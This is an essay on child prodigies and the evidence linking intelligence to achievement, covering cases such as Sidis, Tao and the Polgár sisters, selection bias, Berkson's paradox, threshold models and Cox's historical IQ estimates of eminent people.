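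Two lives, Wiener's and Sidis's, are too few to show how much each cause contributes to success. Suppose that chance plays no part and that each of eight causes adds a fixed amount to a person's success. There are then nine unknown numbers, the eight effects and a starting level, and finding them takes at least nine lives with the causes combined in suitably different ways. All five Harvard boys would still be too few, even if Houghton had lived and somebody had recorded his childhood. The group also cannot show whether 11 was too young for Harvard, since only Sidis entered at that age.

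Wiener thought Sidis's collapse was "in large measure his father's making", though he refused to join in the general condemnation of Boris. Montour thinks Wiener was trying to prevent a comparison with his own father, Leo. That may be so, but Wiener was willing to criticise Leo in the same book.

### Montour's list of successes

Montour knew that a single contrast would not refute the Sidis fallacy, so she looked for more cases. She started with newspaper and magazine reports of accelerated children, from as far back as 1920, because searching the childhoods of famous people would have turned up only successes. She then tried to learn what had become of the children by looking in biographical directories and writing letters.

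This was a real improvement, because a reporter writing about a 13-year-old doesn't know how the child will turn out. Four of the people she describes are:

- Merrill Kenneth Wolf, who took a degree in music at Yale in 1945, when he was barely 14. He entered medical school at 21 and became a professor of neuroanatomy.
- Charles Fefferman, who entered the University of Maryland full time at 14. He had a doctorate at 20 and was a full professor at the University of Chicago at 22. He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1978, the year after her paper.
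- John Rader Platt, who entered Northwestern University at 14, became a physicist and wrote well-known essays on science.
- David Noel Freedman, who entered the City College of New York at 13 and became an authority on Semitic languages.

These people did not burn out, and Fefferman in particular is a strong counterexample to "early ripe, early rot". The second half of the method is flawed, however, because biographical directories list people who have done well. Somebody who has changed jobs, changed names and stopped answering letters is much harder to find, and Sidis did most of this deliberately. Montour rightly warned against assuming that the people she could not find had failed in life, but we cannot assume they succeeded either.

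Northwestern admitted Platt in 1932 as part of an experiment, and the *New York Times* ran a headline about five "prodigies". The five would have made an excellent small study because they were chosen before anyone knew how their lives would turn out, but Montour describes the career of only one.

She also admitted that her method turned up few people under 55. Wolf was then in his mid-forties and Fefferman was 27. She had already profiled both in a bulletin for her research programme, so they were probably on the list because they were prominent.

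In an earlier article, Montour (1976) wrote that Wiener, Berle and a third man had made their marks early "because of" entering college young. Nothing in their biographies establishes that early entry was the cause. She also misidentified Berle, an Assistant Secretary of State, as Secretary of State.

Bruce's book has a cruder form of the same bias. To show that early teaching was safe, he cited John Stuart Mill and the physicist Lord Kelvin, who entered the University of Glasgow as a full undergraduate at ten. Readers knew of both men because they had become famous.

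### The women the directories missed

Few women appear on Montour's list. She cites P. J. B., a gifted girl from an earlier study who achieved more than most women of her generation and would have escaped notice if she had not identified herself. Women who married usually changed their surnames, and directories of the period listed few women.

Smithsonian Magazine describes three girls who were prodigies, including Nathalia Crane and Winifred Stoner. Crane was a nationally known poet at ten. By the end of her teens she had published at least six books of poetry and two novels, but she then wrote little and became a university teacher. Stoner, whose mother wrote books about raising her, had a chaotic adult life that began with marriage to a fake French count. Winifred later advised mothers to spare their children fame.

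Elizabeth Benson is the most useful prodigy to compare with Sidis. At eight she had a recorded IQ of "214 plus", with the "plus" added because her testers had run out of questions. She finished high school at 12 and published a book at 13. In 1934 a reporter found her, aged about 21, married and working as a cashier in New York. *Time* praised her for turning out so normal, although ten years earlier the press had treated much the same discovery about Sidis as a disaster.

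Benson later became a Communist organiser, left the party in 1968, took a law degree and practised as a labour lawyer. Someone who looked her up would have found a clever cashier, a political agitator or a successful professional, depending on the year.

### Later lives

Terence Tao, born in Adelaide in 1975, is the modern success people mention most often. At eight he scored 760 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test usually taken at about 17. In 1988 he won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he is still the youngest person to have done so. He became a full professor at 24 and won the Fields Medal in 2006. His parents moved him up one subject at a time, and for a while he attended primary school and high school in the same week.

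Ruth Lawrence had a much more intense start. Her father taught her at home in England and went with her to Oxford, where she earned a first-class degree in mathematics in 1985, at 13. She had a doctorate at 17 and later joined the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 1990 she published a way of representing braids, tangles of strands that mathematicians study using algebra. About a decade later, other mathematicians used it to solve a well-known problem.

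Lawrence has not become a household name as an adult, and she fits neither of the usual stories about prodigies. In a passage that Hulbert quotes, Wiener complained that the public hears about prodigies who fail tragically or succeed brilliantly, while a moderate success after a sensational childhood is "an anticlimax".

Kim Ung-yong of South Korea has objected to being called a failure. Born in 1962, he solved calculus problems on Japanese television as a small child, and the *Guinness Book of Records* once listed his IQ as 210. The story that he worked for NASA as a boy rests mainly on his own account. He later studied civil engineering and took a job with a regional development company. In a 2010 interview with the *Korea Herald*, he said he was happy with this life and asked why people should call his happiness a failure. He became a university professor a few years later.

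Christopher Langan, born in 1952, is a poor match for Sidis, although popular writers often compare them. He grew up poor, with a violent stepfather, dropped out of college and worked for years as a bouncer on Long Island. *Esquire* made him famous in 1999 as one of the smartest men in America. There is little independent record of what he could do as a child. The press has put his IQ at around 195, and the most quoted evidence is his near-perfect score on the Mega Test, a set of 48 puzzles that people solved at home with no time limit. The test has the same calibration problem as others that claim to measure IQs far above 160. His theory of reality has had almost no influence on philosophers or physicists. He may be a wasted genius, or he may have had a very high but less extreme ability and a bad start.

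The upbringing of the Polgár sisters was closer to an experiment. László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, announced before his daughters were born that he could raise any healthy child to be a genius. He and his wife Klára taught Susan, Sofia and Judit at home, with chess as their speciality. Susan became women's world champion. Judit became a grandmaster at 15, then the youngest ever, and rose to eighth in the world rankings of men and women combined.

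The success of the three Polgár sisters is strong evidence that parents in an ordinary home can deliberately raise world-class chess players, since three successes in three attempts are very unlikely to be luck. It doesn't show that any child would do, because the girls' genes and lessons came from the same parents, as Sidis's did, and no unrelated child went through the programme. The sisters also reached different levels, with Judit's rating peaking at 2735 and Sofia's at 2505. The chess rating formula predicts that a player with a 230-point advantage will take about 79 percent of the points in a long match. Inborn ability could explain the gap, but so could different amounts of practice, or parents who had become better teachers by the third child.

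In February 2025, Hannah Cairo, aged 17, posted a counterexample to the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture, a claim from the 1980s about how waves can concentrate along lines. She grew up in the Bahamas, where she was homeschooled, and found the counterexample after taking a graduate course at Berkeley. The University of Maryland accepted her for a doctorate although she had no high school diploma or college degree. It is too early to know how the rest of her career will go. She was past the usual age limit for a prodigy, but her result, unlike Sidis's lecture, was new mathematics.

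### John von Neumann

People who think extraordinary intelligence brings extraordinary achievement usually cite John von Neumann, born in Budapest in 1903. The evidence about him varies in quality.

John von Neumann's publications are beyond dispute. At 19 he published the definition of ordinal numbers that set theorists still use. He earned a doctorate at 22, proved the founding theorem of game theory at 24, and wrote a mathematical foundation for quantum mechanics before he was 30. In 1945 he described the design that most later computers were based on.

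Colleagues' memories are the next best evidence. Herman Goldstine, who worked with von Neumann on computers, wrote that he once asked him how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and that von Neumann recited it until Goldstine told him to stop ten or fifteen minutes later. The account is firsthand, but Goldstine wrote it down long afterwards.

The stories about von Neumann's childhood are weaker evidence. At six, he supposedly divided eight-digit numbers in his head and joked with his father in ancient Greek. Paul Halmos, once his assistant, repeated such stories in a 1973 essay, *The Legend of John von Neumann*. They may well be true, but they come from family and friends, like the stories about Sidis. No reliable IQ score exists for either man.

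Dozens of people witnessed Sidis's lecture at 11, and nothing von Neumann did at that age is as well documented. But von Neumann's adult work fills six volumes, while Sidis left no mathematics from his adult life. Von Neumann's father, a rich banker, hired university mathematicians to tutor him but kept him at school with boys his own age. A case against acceleration based on this comparison would be as weak as Montour's case for acceleration based on Wiener.

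### Studies of prodigies as a group

All these cases depend on what people happened to write down, but a few psychologists have met and tested prodigies themselves. David Henry Feldman followed six boys for up to ten years and described them in *Nature's Gambit* (1986), written with Lynn Goldsmith. Two were chess players, and the others included a composer, a writer and a boy who excelled at nearly everything.

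Feldman gave three of the six boys he studied tests of general development, including logical reasoning and moral judgement. Outside their special field, they reasoned much like other bright children of their age. He concluded that a prodigy needs a rare coincidence of talent, family, teachers and a field that a child can learn early. Chess and music have clear rules and well-ordered lessons, which may be why they produce so many prodigies while law and history produce hardly any. Feldman's theory is based on these six cases, which are far too few to test it.

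In 2012, Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach, a former violin prodigy, reported on eight prodigies to whom Ruthsatz had given a standard IQ test. Their full-scale IQs ranged from 108 to 147. All eight scored at or above the 99th percentile in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and they paid unusually close attention to detail. Three had been diagnosed with autism.

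By 2014 Ruthsatz and her colleagues had tested 18 prodigies:

| Field | Prodigies tested | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 140 |
| Music | 8 | 129 |
| Art | 5 | 108 |

The prodigies' IQ scores ranged from 100 to 147 and averaged 126. Nearly a third of all people score 108 or more, so a child can draw at an adult level without an exceptional IQ score. The mathematicians were very able, but about one person in a thousand reaches even the highest score in the whole group.

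The samples are tiny, and many of the children were already well known, so the averages could change substantially in a larger group. The range of IQs is harder to attribute to the choice of sample. Some real prodigies have ordinary IQs, so their later careers cannot show whether a very high IQ helps. This undermines the starting assumption of the argument from prodigies, that they are all far more intelligent than other people.

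Wiener, Fefferman and Tao each disprove the claim that prodigies always burn out, and Berle's success shows that early teaching by an ambitious father is not enough to ruin a child. But a few examples cannot test the Sidis fallacy, the belief that such talent rarely matures, because it concerns how often prodigies succeed. Testing it would require listing prodigies before knowing how they turned out, then tracing every one of them, including those who took ordinary jobs such as cashier.

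## Selection of cases and the arithmetic of rare abilities

We know about Sidis, Wiener and Benson because somebody decided to write about them, so they are not a random sample of the gifted children of their day. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the way cases are picked depends on the thing being studied. The distortion is unusually bad for famous prodigies, because their fame so often depends on how they turned out.

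### How a life becomes an example

To become known as a prodigy, a child needs a field in which children can perform in front of adults, and usually a parent or teacher willing to talk to reporters. A farm girl who taught herself calculus in 1910 and told nobody would not appear in any article about prodigies. Writers must also find the prodigy's adult life interesting. They tend to choose people who won a Fields Medal or ended up operating an adding machine over those who had steady careers in offices or hospitals.

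After that, people have to want to repeat the story. Montour quotes Hickok, who argued in 1947 against moving the Quiz Kids, the child stars of a radio programme, ahead of their school grades. Hickok claimed that Sidis wrote a treatise on anatomy at five, lectured on astronomy at nine and graduated summa cum laude at 15, then ended up as an unsuccessful bookkeeper. Sidis actually lectured on geometry at 11 and graduated at 16 with the lower distinction of cum laude. The mistakes all make him seem more brilliant as a child, which makes his fall seem greater. Montour found that people were also still repeating a false rumour that he had killed himself, which makes the end of his life seem worse than it was.

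Suppose a country has 1,000 prodigies. Of these, 20 become famous, 20 fail in some striking way and 960 have decent careers. Journalists write about half of the famous prodigies, half of those who fail and one in a hundred of the rest. Readers then hear of ten successes, ten failures and about ten ordinary careers. They will think that a third of prodigies fail badly, when the true figure is one in fifty.

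*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because of how they ended. *Survivorship bias* is the form of it that includes only the successes, as in Montour's biographical directories. Adding famous successes to a collection of famous failures doesn't correct the problem, because both groups leave out the 960 decent careers.

People can also select themselves. In *Giftedness and genius*, the intelligence researcher Arthur Jensen quotes a professor of biophysics who thought most members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, were dilettantes. Jensen replies that people who lack focus may be the ones drawn to join, and that most highly gifted people never do.

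### When people qualify by being either able or successful

A more surprising distortion appears when a collection includes people for either of two reasons. Here is an invented population of 10,000:

| | Very successful | Not very successful |
|---|---|---|
| Very able | 10 | 90 |
| Not very able | 90 | 9,810 |

Ability helps in this population. One in ten very able people is very successful, compared with about one in 110 of the others. Across all 10,000 people, the correlation between being very able and being very successful is about +0.09.

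Now suppose somebody writes a book about remarkable people and includes everyone who is very able, very successful or both. The book covers 190 people. Of the 100 who are very able, 90 are not very successful. The other 90 people are not very able, so they are in the book because they are very successful. Within the book the correlation between ability and success is −0.9, and a reader would conclude that great ability nearly rules out success.

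Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Popular discussions of genius risk it whenever they put Sidis and Langan, chosen for their reputed IQs, beside Nobel laureates, chosen for their prizes. A reader's comment on Gregory Lewis's post *Why the tails come apart* (2014), on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Pupils with high maths scores on the SAT tend to have high verbal scores too. But a selective school admits pupils with roughly the same total score, so within the school those who are better at maths tend to be worse at the verbal part.

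### One world without a ceiling and one with

Even if cases were chosen perfectly fairly, we would still have to ask how much one life can show. We can answer that with a simple model. As in the earlier example, intelligence and achievement both follow the bell curve, and the relationship between them is linear, with no ceiling and an invented correlation of 0.5.

On a bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million is at least 5 standard deviations above average in intelligence. If the correlation between intelligence and achievement is 0.5, a woman 5 standard deviations above average in intelligence has an expected achievement 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 standard deviations above average. The achievements of people with her intelligence vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87.

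If success means achievement more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches, she would need to score 1.5 above her expected 2.5. That is about 1.73 of these smaller standard deviations (1.5 ÷ 0.87), and about 4 percent of people like her reach it.

So even if intelligence never stopped helping, 96 percent of these extraordinarily intelligent people would "fail". Their 4 percent success rate would still be about 1,300 times that of the general population, in which 99.997 percent fail.

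In the second world, intelligence beyond 3 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 145, adds nothing to achievement. This is the threshold claim with an unusually high threshold. The same woman now has the prospects of somebody at 3, so her expected achievement is 1.5. To pass 4 she must exceed that expectation by more than 2.5, and only about 0.2 percent of people like her do.

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence in one world divided by its probability in the other. A failure has a probability of 99.8 percent in the world with the ceiling and 95.8 percent in the world without it, so one failure favours the ceiling by 1.04 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should raise the probability of the ceiling from 50 percent to 51 percent. A success has a probability of 0.19 percent with the ceiling and 4.2 percent without it, so one success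 favours the world without a ceiling by about 21 to 1. Starting again from 50 percent, the same person should raise the probability of that world to more than 95 percent.

The table repeats the sums for a weaker and a stronger correlation.

| Correlation | Successes, no ceiling | Successes, ceiling at IQ 145 | One failure favours the ceiling by | One success favours no ceiling by | Failures that offset one success |
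|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44% | 0.06% | 1.004 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 0.19% | 1.04 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.39% | 1.3 to 1 | 62 to 1 | 15 |

If the correlation is 0.3, success is so rare with or without a ceiling that a failure is almost no evidence either way. If it is 0.7, about a quarter of these people should succeed if there is no ceiling, so a run of failures would soon become evidence for one. If the ceiling were at an IQ of 120, the usual threshold, and the correlation were 0.5, one success would favor the absence of a ceiling by about 700 to 1.

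One objection to this arithmetic is that it treats everyone who falls short of 4 in achievement alike, whether they became respected professors or clerks. Without a ceiling, half of the people at 5 in intelligence reach at least 2.5 in achievement, which puts them in the top one in 160. Only 0.2 percent of people at 5 do worse than the average person, compared with 4 percent if there is a ceiling. So someone at 5 who achieved less than the average person would be 21 to 1 evidence for a ceiling, exactly as strong as the evidence a success gives against one. Sidis could therefore be strong evidence for a ceiling after all.

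### What Sidis and von Neumann are worth as evidence

All these ratios require that somebody measured the person's intelligence and picked them before knowing the outcome. Neither Sidis nor von Neumann fully meets that condition.

Reporters noticed Sidis early, along with several other Harvard students, but only he became the standard example of a prodigy, because of what happened to him later. Placing him 5 standard deviations above the mean is also a guess. He wrote a book on physics at 21, so it isn't obvious that he achieved less than the average person, unless achievement is measured by pay.

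Most people who repeat the stories of von Neumann's childhood do so because he became a great mathematician, and they rate his intelligence so highly partly because of his theorems. Using those theorems as evidence of what intelligence achieves therefore counts them twice.

We can estimate how much this kind of picking changes the odds. When the two men were born, the world had about 1.7 billion people, so the bell curve would put roughly 500 of them at 5 or more. For simplicity, we can treat all 500 as exactly 5 and assume that von Neumann is famous because he was the most successful of them. We then learn only that at least one of the 500 succeeded. Without a ceiling, about 21 successes would be expected, so at least one is practically certain. With the ceiling, about one would be expected, and the chance of at least one is 62 percent. His success therefore favours the world without a ceiling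 by only about 1.6 to 1, instead of 21 to 1.

If Sidis is famous as the least successful of the same 500, his life is evidence for the ceiling by 1.6 to 1, the reverse of the earlier result, so the two most famous cases cancel out.

The figure of 500 is debatable, because most children born around 1900 had no chance of a university education and very few had a father who talked to newspapers. If the pool was smaller, each life is stronger evidence. Nobody can say how much stronger, because the size of the pool is unknown for both men.

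### Who makes the discoveries

A *base rate* is how common something is in the whole population. Ignoring it leads to a common mistake about great scientists.

On the bell curve, about 8.7 percent of people have an IQ between 120 and 140, while about one in 650,000 has an IQ above 170. The lower group is therefore about 57,000 times as large. If each person above 170 were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery as each person in the lower group, the lower group would still make about 57 discoveries for every one made by the higher group.

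So it isn't surprising that great scientists tend to report IQs far below 170. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes the software engineer François Chollet, who uses such scores to argue that an IQ of 170 is worth no more than one of 130. But the scores would look much the same if an IQ of 170 were worth a thousand times as much. Testing his claim requires comparing the number of discoveries per person at each IQ level.

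The straight-line model produces less than a thousandfold advantage. At a correlation of 0.5, somebody with an IQ of 170 is about a hundred times as likely as somebody with an IQ of 130 to be more than 4 standard deviations above average in achievement. Even an advantage that large would hardly show in a list of famous scientists and their IQs.

### Regression to the mean

The woman in the model who scores 5 in intelligence has an expected achievement of 2.5. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people with an extreme score on one measure to score less extremely on any other measure that correlates with it imperfectly. Her achievement can fall short of 5 without anything going wrong in her life, because reaching 5 would also require her to be exceptional in the other things that matter, such as health, effort, teachers and luck, and there is no reason to expect that of somebody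 picked for her intelligence alone.

Jensen describes a symposium speaker who "apparently had never heard of statistical regression". The speaker was alarmed that too many pupils with IQs in the top 1 percent had not reached the top as adults, and that many pupils who were only in the top quarter had done about as well. He blamed the schools. But if intelligence and achievement correlate at 0.5, only about 13 in 100 people in the top 1 percent for intelligence would also be in the top 1 percent for achievement. That is 13 times the base rate, but it still leaves out the other 87, so the speaker couldn't conclude from his figures that the schools were bad.

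For prodigies, regression to the mean happens twice, first from childhood ability to adult ability and then from adult ability to achievement. Suppose a boy scores 5 standard deviations above the mean on an ability test at age eight, and scores at that age correlate at 0.8 (an invented figure) with adult scores. His expected adult score is 4. If his early lead helps his career only through his adult ability, his expected achievement is 2, rather than the 2.5 expected of an adult who scores 5. Even without exhaustion or bad parenting, his chance of passing 4 in achievement drops from about 4 percent to 1.5 percent.

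Conversely, in the same model, people 4 standard deviations above the mean in achievement average only 2 above it in intelligence, which is an IQ of 130. We would therefore expect a group of very eminent people to have an average IQ of about 130 even if the benefit of intelligence had no ceiling.

### Why the most intelligent are not the most successful

Lewis starts with examples of the same pattern at the very top. The fastest servers in tennis are good players, but they aren't the best of their time. Many thousands of American men are taller than the average player in the National Basketball Association but don't play in the league. Scott Alexander's follow-up, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, adds a graph in which the person with the strongest arm has a strong grip, but not the strongest.

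One possible reason is that a helpful trait becomes harmful in excess. Very tall players may be clumsy, and an extremely high IQ might bring a greater risk of mental illness. Lewis thinks such drawbacks are probably common. But the pattern appears almost everywhere, even with height and weight, for example, where the tallest people aren't the heaviest, so he looked for an explanation that didn't need a separate hidden drawback each time.

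In his example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and around 500 are 3 above it. The ten are richer on average, because they are more intelligent and no less conscientious. But the most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in that trait, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. Adding the two traits gives the best of the ten a total of 5.5 and the best of the 500 a total of 6, so the richest person will probably come from the larger group.

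Intelligence has no ceiling in this example, and its correlation with wealth is 0.71, much stronger than in the earlier model. The richest person still probably isn't the most intelligent. Lewis points out that this is no reason to bet against the more intelligent person in any single comparison, just as one should still expect a man of 6 feet 11 to be better at basketball than a man of 6 feet 4.

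His post confuses the correlation with the R-square. It describes a link in which a person at 4 on one measure averages 2 on the other, and says this is an "R-square" of 0.5, accounting for half of the variance. But 0.5 is the correlation. The R-square is the correlation squared, 0.25, so the link accounts for only a quarter of the variance between people.

A commenter, candide iii, objected that Lewis's graphs and regression to the mean only restate the observation and don't explain it. The objection is right, since saying that Sidis "regressed to the mean" gives no cause for anything he did. The commenter accepted the example with two traits as an explanation because it identifies the other things that affect the outcome.

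### Shockley's product of factors

In Lewis's example the traits add up, so enough intelligence can make up for any amount of laziness. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for his views on eugenics, proposed that the traits multiply. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he counted publications and found that some scientists produced at least fifty times as many as others, a far larger difference than in how fast people can run a mile.

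The ecologist Brian McGill sets out the argument in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write adequately, make use of criticism, submit the paper and persist with the journal's corrections. The rate of publication is proportional to the chance of completing all eight steps, which is the chances of completing each step multiplied together.

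Small differences at each step then multiply into a large one. A scientist who is 50 percent better than average at each of the eight steps will publish 1.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 26, times as much as the average scientist. A fiftyfold gap between two people requires a ratio of only 1.63 at each step.

McGill's most important conclusion for prodigies is that one factor near zero keeps the whole product low. A man who is 50 percent better than average at seven of the steps but has only a twentieth of the usual willingness to submit his work would produce 1.5<sup>7</sup> × 0.05, or 0.85, times the average output. Doubling his talent for finding problems would raise his output above average but leave it far below that of the leaders. If his willingness were zero, no amount of talent would help. Sidis submitted no mathematics to anyone after his early twenties, so his record would look the same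 whether his mathematical ability was good or immense.

This also answers much of the objection about the clerk. Under the bell curve, somebody at 5 in intelligence would very rarely do worse than average, but the curve did not account for people who drop out altogether. If 5 percent of people at every level of ability drop out because of illness, arrest or lack of interest, about 5.2 percent of people at 5 will end up below average if there is no ceiling, and 9 percent if there is one. The likelihood ratio for such a failure falls from 21 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, even before allowing for how the clerk became famous.

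Jensen uses a similar formula, in which genius is the product of high ability, high productivity and high creativity. If the other factors stay the same, doubling a person's ability doubles the product, whatever level they start from. The formula therefore implies that more ability still helps beyond the minimum needed for success, although Jensen also calls giftedness a "threshold trait", which could suggest that it doesn't.

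The main evidence for Shockley's model is how output is distributed among people. If output is the product of many independent factors, it should follow a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithms of people's totals form a bell curve. Most people would then produce little and a few would produce a great deal, which is roughly what Shockley found.

That shape isn't proof, however. Zener (1970) proposes his own theory of Shockley's data, based on environmental factors. Several readers of McGill's article suggested the Matthew effect, in which early success brings money, collaborators and attention, and these bring more success. This could leave scientists of identical ability with very unequal totals. It would also make a bad start damaging, since somebody who left research at 21 would lose everything that early papers might have led to.

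### Can these models excuse any failure?

A sceptic could fairly object that no single life counts against this account, because its defenders can credit a brilliant child's success to intelligence and blame her failure on a lack of motivation. Any correlation below 1 permits any individual outcome, and if achievement is a product of several factors, they can always attribute a failure to a factor other than intelligence. The explanation becomes circular when the only evidence that somebody lacked motivation is that he produced nothing.

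Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the other factors separately, preferably before the outcome. Jensen makes an odd attempt at this. He suggests that productive people have more "mental energy", partly because uric acid in their blood stimulates the brain as caffeine does. He cites a 1974 study in which university professors' uric acid levels correlated at 0.37 with their rates of publication. The correlation could easily have another cause, such as diet or age, but a blood test, unlike a remark about Sidis's lack of drive, can show that the explanation is wrong.

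Data on groups can contradict the models much more easily than data on individuals can. Suppose 100 children with IQs of 145 and 100 with IQs of 160 were all traced 40 years later, whether or not they had become famous. At a correlation of 0.5 with no ceiling, the first group should average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in achievement and the second group 2. With a ceiling at 145, both should average 1.5. Chance would typically shift the gap between the groups by only about 0.12, so a gap near zero would be strong evidence against the straight-line model.

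Such a study would need a test that can distinguish an IQ of 145 from one of 160, which is at the limit of what existing tests can do. It would also need a measure of achievement that distinguishes among high achievers. If "has a professional job" were the highest grade, the results would appear to show a ceiling whether or not one existed.

Shockley's model can be tested in a different way. If the factors multiply, a given increase in ability should add many more papers among hard-working scientists than among idle ones; if the factors add, it should add the same number in both groups. And if very able people fail for lack of motivation, health or opportunity, records from before their careers began should show that those who later failed had less of these than those who succeeded. If they had just as much, a missing factor would not explain their failure.

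## Eminent adults traced back to childhood

The first researchers started with people who were already famous and tried to work out how able they had been when young, which was faster than following children for forty years.

Francis Galton began this kind of study with *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He had no tests, so he took a man's reputation as the measure of his natural ability, and he drew up family trees of judges, statesmen, poets and scientists. By his standard, about one man in 4,000 was eminent, but the rate was far higher among the close relatives of eminent men. Galton concluded that genius is fixed at birth (Simonton, 2008). The family trees can't establish that, because a judge's son benefits from his father's social connections as well as his genes.

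Galton also believed that a man of great ability and energy would become eminent whatever stood in his way. If he was right, hardly any able people remain obscure, so this method misses few of them.

### Catharine Cox's 301 geniuses

The most thorough study of this kind is Cox (1926), in *Genetic studies of genius*. Catharine Cox was a graduate student of Lewis Terman at Stanford. Terman was already following some 1,500 bright children to see whether they would become geniuses, so Cox worked backward, studying the childhoods of people who had become geniuses to see whether they had been bright.

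Catharine Cox began with an existing list that ranked historical figures by the space they took up in reference works. According to Walberg (1978), she removed aristocrats and nobles, everyone born before 1450 and everyone below the 510th name. She also needed a usable record of each person's early life. That left 301 people: 192 creators, such as writers and scientists, and 109 leaders. All were dead, and Simonton (2020) gives their average year of birth as 1705.

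Cox and her helpers searched more than 3,000 biographies, encyclopedias and collections of letters and wrote a chronology of each person's development. She and two associates each separately used the chronologies to estimate two IQs per person, one for childhood up to 17 and one for ages 17 to 26.

These were ratio IQs, and Terman had already shown how to get one from a biography by trying it on Galton. An extract from one of Simonton's books, Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* (2018), goes through the evidence. In a letter to his sister, Galton wrote that he was four, could read any English book, knew 52 lines of Latin poetry, could add any sum and could multiply by most of the numbers up to 11. (He had claimed nine and eleven too, then thought better of it. He scratched one out so hard that he made a hole and pasted paper over the other.)

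On Terman's scale, an average four-year-old can name a key, a knife and a penny and repeat three numbers. An average child can copy a written sentence at seven and write from dictation at eight. Galton at four was therefore doing the work of an eight-year-old, which gives an IQ of 8 ÷ 4 × 100 = 200. Terman put his IQ at nearly 200.

The result is very sensitive to the age used, though. Galton dated the letter the day before his fifth birthday, and dividing the same mental age by five instead of four gives an IQ of 160. Terman had other evidence about Galton's childhood, so his estimate doesn't depend on this letter alone, but for many of Cox's subjects only a few such anecdotes survive.

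Cox's team gave the philosopher John Stuart Mill a childhood IQ of 190, the highest in the study. By his own account, Mill started Greek at three and read six of Plato's dialogues at seven, though he admitted he could not have understood the last one. If reading Plato in Greek is work for a schoolboy of 13, Mill's IQ at seven works out to 13 ÷ 7 × 100, or 186. But his father had been teaching him Greek for four years by then. Mill thought any healthy child of average capacity could have done the same with those lessons. He was surely too modest, but nobody can tell from the chronology how much of the 190 reflected his ability rather than his father's teaching.

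Michael Faraday, who discovered how to generate electricity with a magnet, was a blacksmith's son with very little schooling, and at 13 he was running errands for a bookseller. His estimated IQ was only about 105 for childhood but about 150 for the years from 17 to 26, when he was attending scientific lectures and working in a laboratory. It seems more likely that nobody had written down anything clever he did as a boy than that his intelligence rose by 45 points.

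Cox saw that thin records pulled the estimates towards the average, because a rater with almost nothing to go on will write down a number not far above 100. She therefore devised a correction that raised the scores, by more where the evidence was poorer. The uncorrected averages were about 135 for childhood and 145 for youth, and she argued that the true average was above 160. Her correction assumes that the missing evidence would have shown a brilliant child. That is a reasonable guess for Faraday, but the high average depends partly on such guesses.

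The raters agreed fairly well. Walberg reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 between their estimates, and 0.82 between the averages for the two age periods. He considers this comparable with ordinary intelligence tests. McCurdy (1957) notes that the estimates were more reliable for people with fuller records. But the raters all read the same chronologies and knew what their subjects had gone on to achieve, so they could agree closely and still all be wrong.

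### The correlation with eminence

Cox found a correlation of about 0.25 between estimated IQ and rank in eminence, which fell to about 0.16 when she allowed for the quality of the records. At 0.16, differences in IQ account for less than 3 percent of the differences in rank.

A higher IQ did not always mean greater fame. Napoleon ranked first in fame with an estimated IQ of at most 145, while the Venetian historian Paolo Sarpi ranked 242nd with one of the highest estimates, up to 195. Generals and admirals scored about 20 points below everyone else, so part of any link between IQ and fame depends on how much space the reference works gave to battles.

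Cox also had two people rate 100 of her subjects on 67 character traits. She concluded that people with high intelligence and the greatest persistence achieve more than people with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence. This fits Shockley's idea that the ingredients of success multiply, but the ratings are poor evidence for it. The two raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.53, and on some traits it was only 0.13. It is also hard to read about someone who finished a great work without concluding that they were persistent.

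Stephen Jay Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist, argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that Cox's IQ estimates measure how much we know about a person's childhood. Copernicus, Cervantes and Faraday all got about 105, and almost nothing is known about any of them as boys. If Gould is right, the estimates could correlate with eminence even if intelligence played no part, because biographers collect more stories about the clever childhoods of famous people, and those stories raise the estimates.

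Gould's objection seriously undermines the individual scores, and some, such as Cox's IQ for Copernicus, are too unreliable to quote. It does less damage to the claim that the group as a whole was bright, because the fullest records, those of people such as Mill and Goethe, describe remarkable children. How much it weakens the correlation depends on how much of the correlation remains after controlling for the quality of the records.

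Simonton has answered this question in two different ways. In a 1976 re-analysis, summarised in his *Select Publication Abstracts*, he found that Cox's correlation was an artefact. Data quality explained part of it, and a bias in how the sample was spread over time explained more. Such a bias could arise if, for example, somebody born in 1500 needed both great fame and a strikingly precocious childhood to leave enough records for Cox, while somebody born in 1780 needed less of either. IQ and eminence would then be correlated across the centuries even if they were unrelated among people of the same generation.

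In 2009, Simonton and Anna Song restudied 282 of Cox's subjects, using unpublished ratings of their health when young. *Eminence, IQ, Physical and Mental Health, and Achievement Domain* reports in its abstract that eminence rises with IQ. A 2018 extract in Nautilus says that the correlation remains after correcting for poor records and that other studies have replicated it, but does not mention the 1976 verdict. In a 2016 abstract, Simonton calls the relation between IQ and genius small and heavily dependent on the field.

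The 2009 paper isn't independent support, because it uses Cox's own estimates. Together, the re-analyses leave a weak positive link that may be partly or wholly an artefact.

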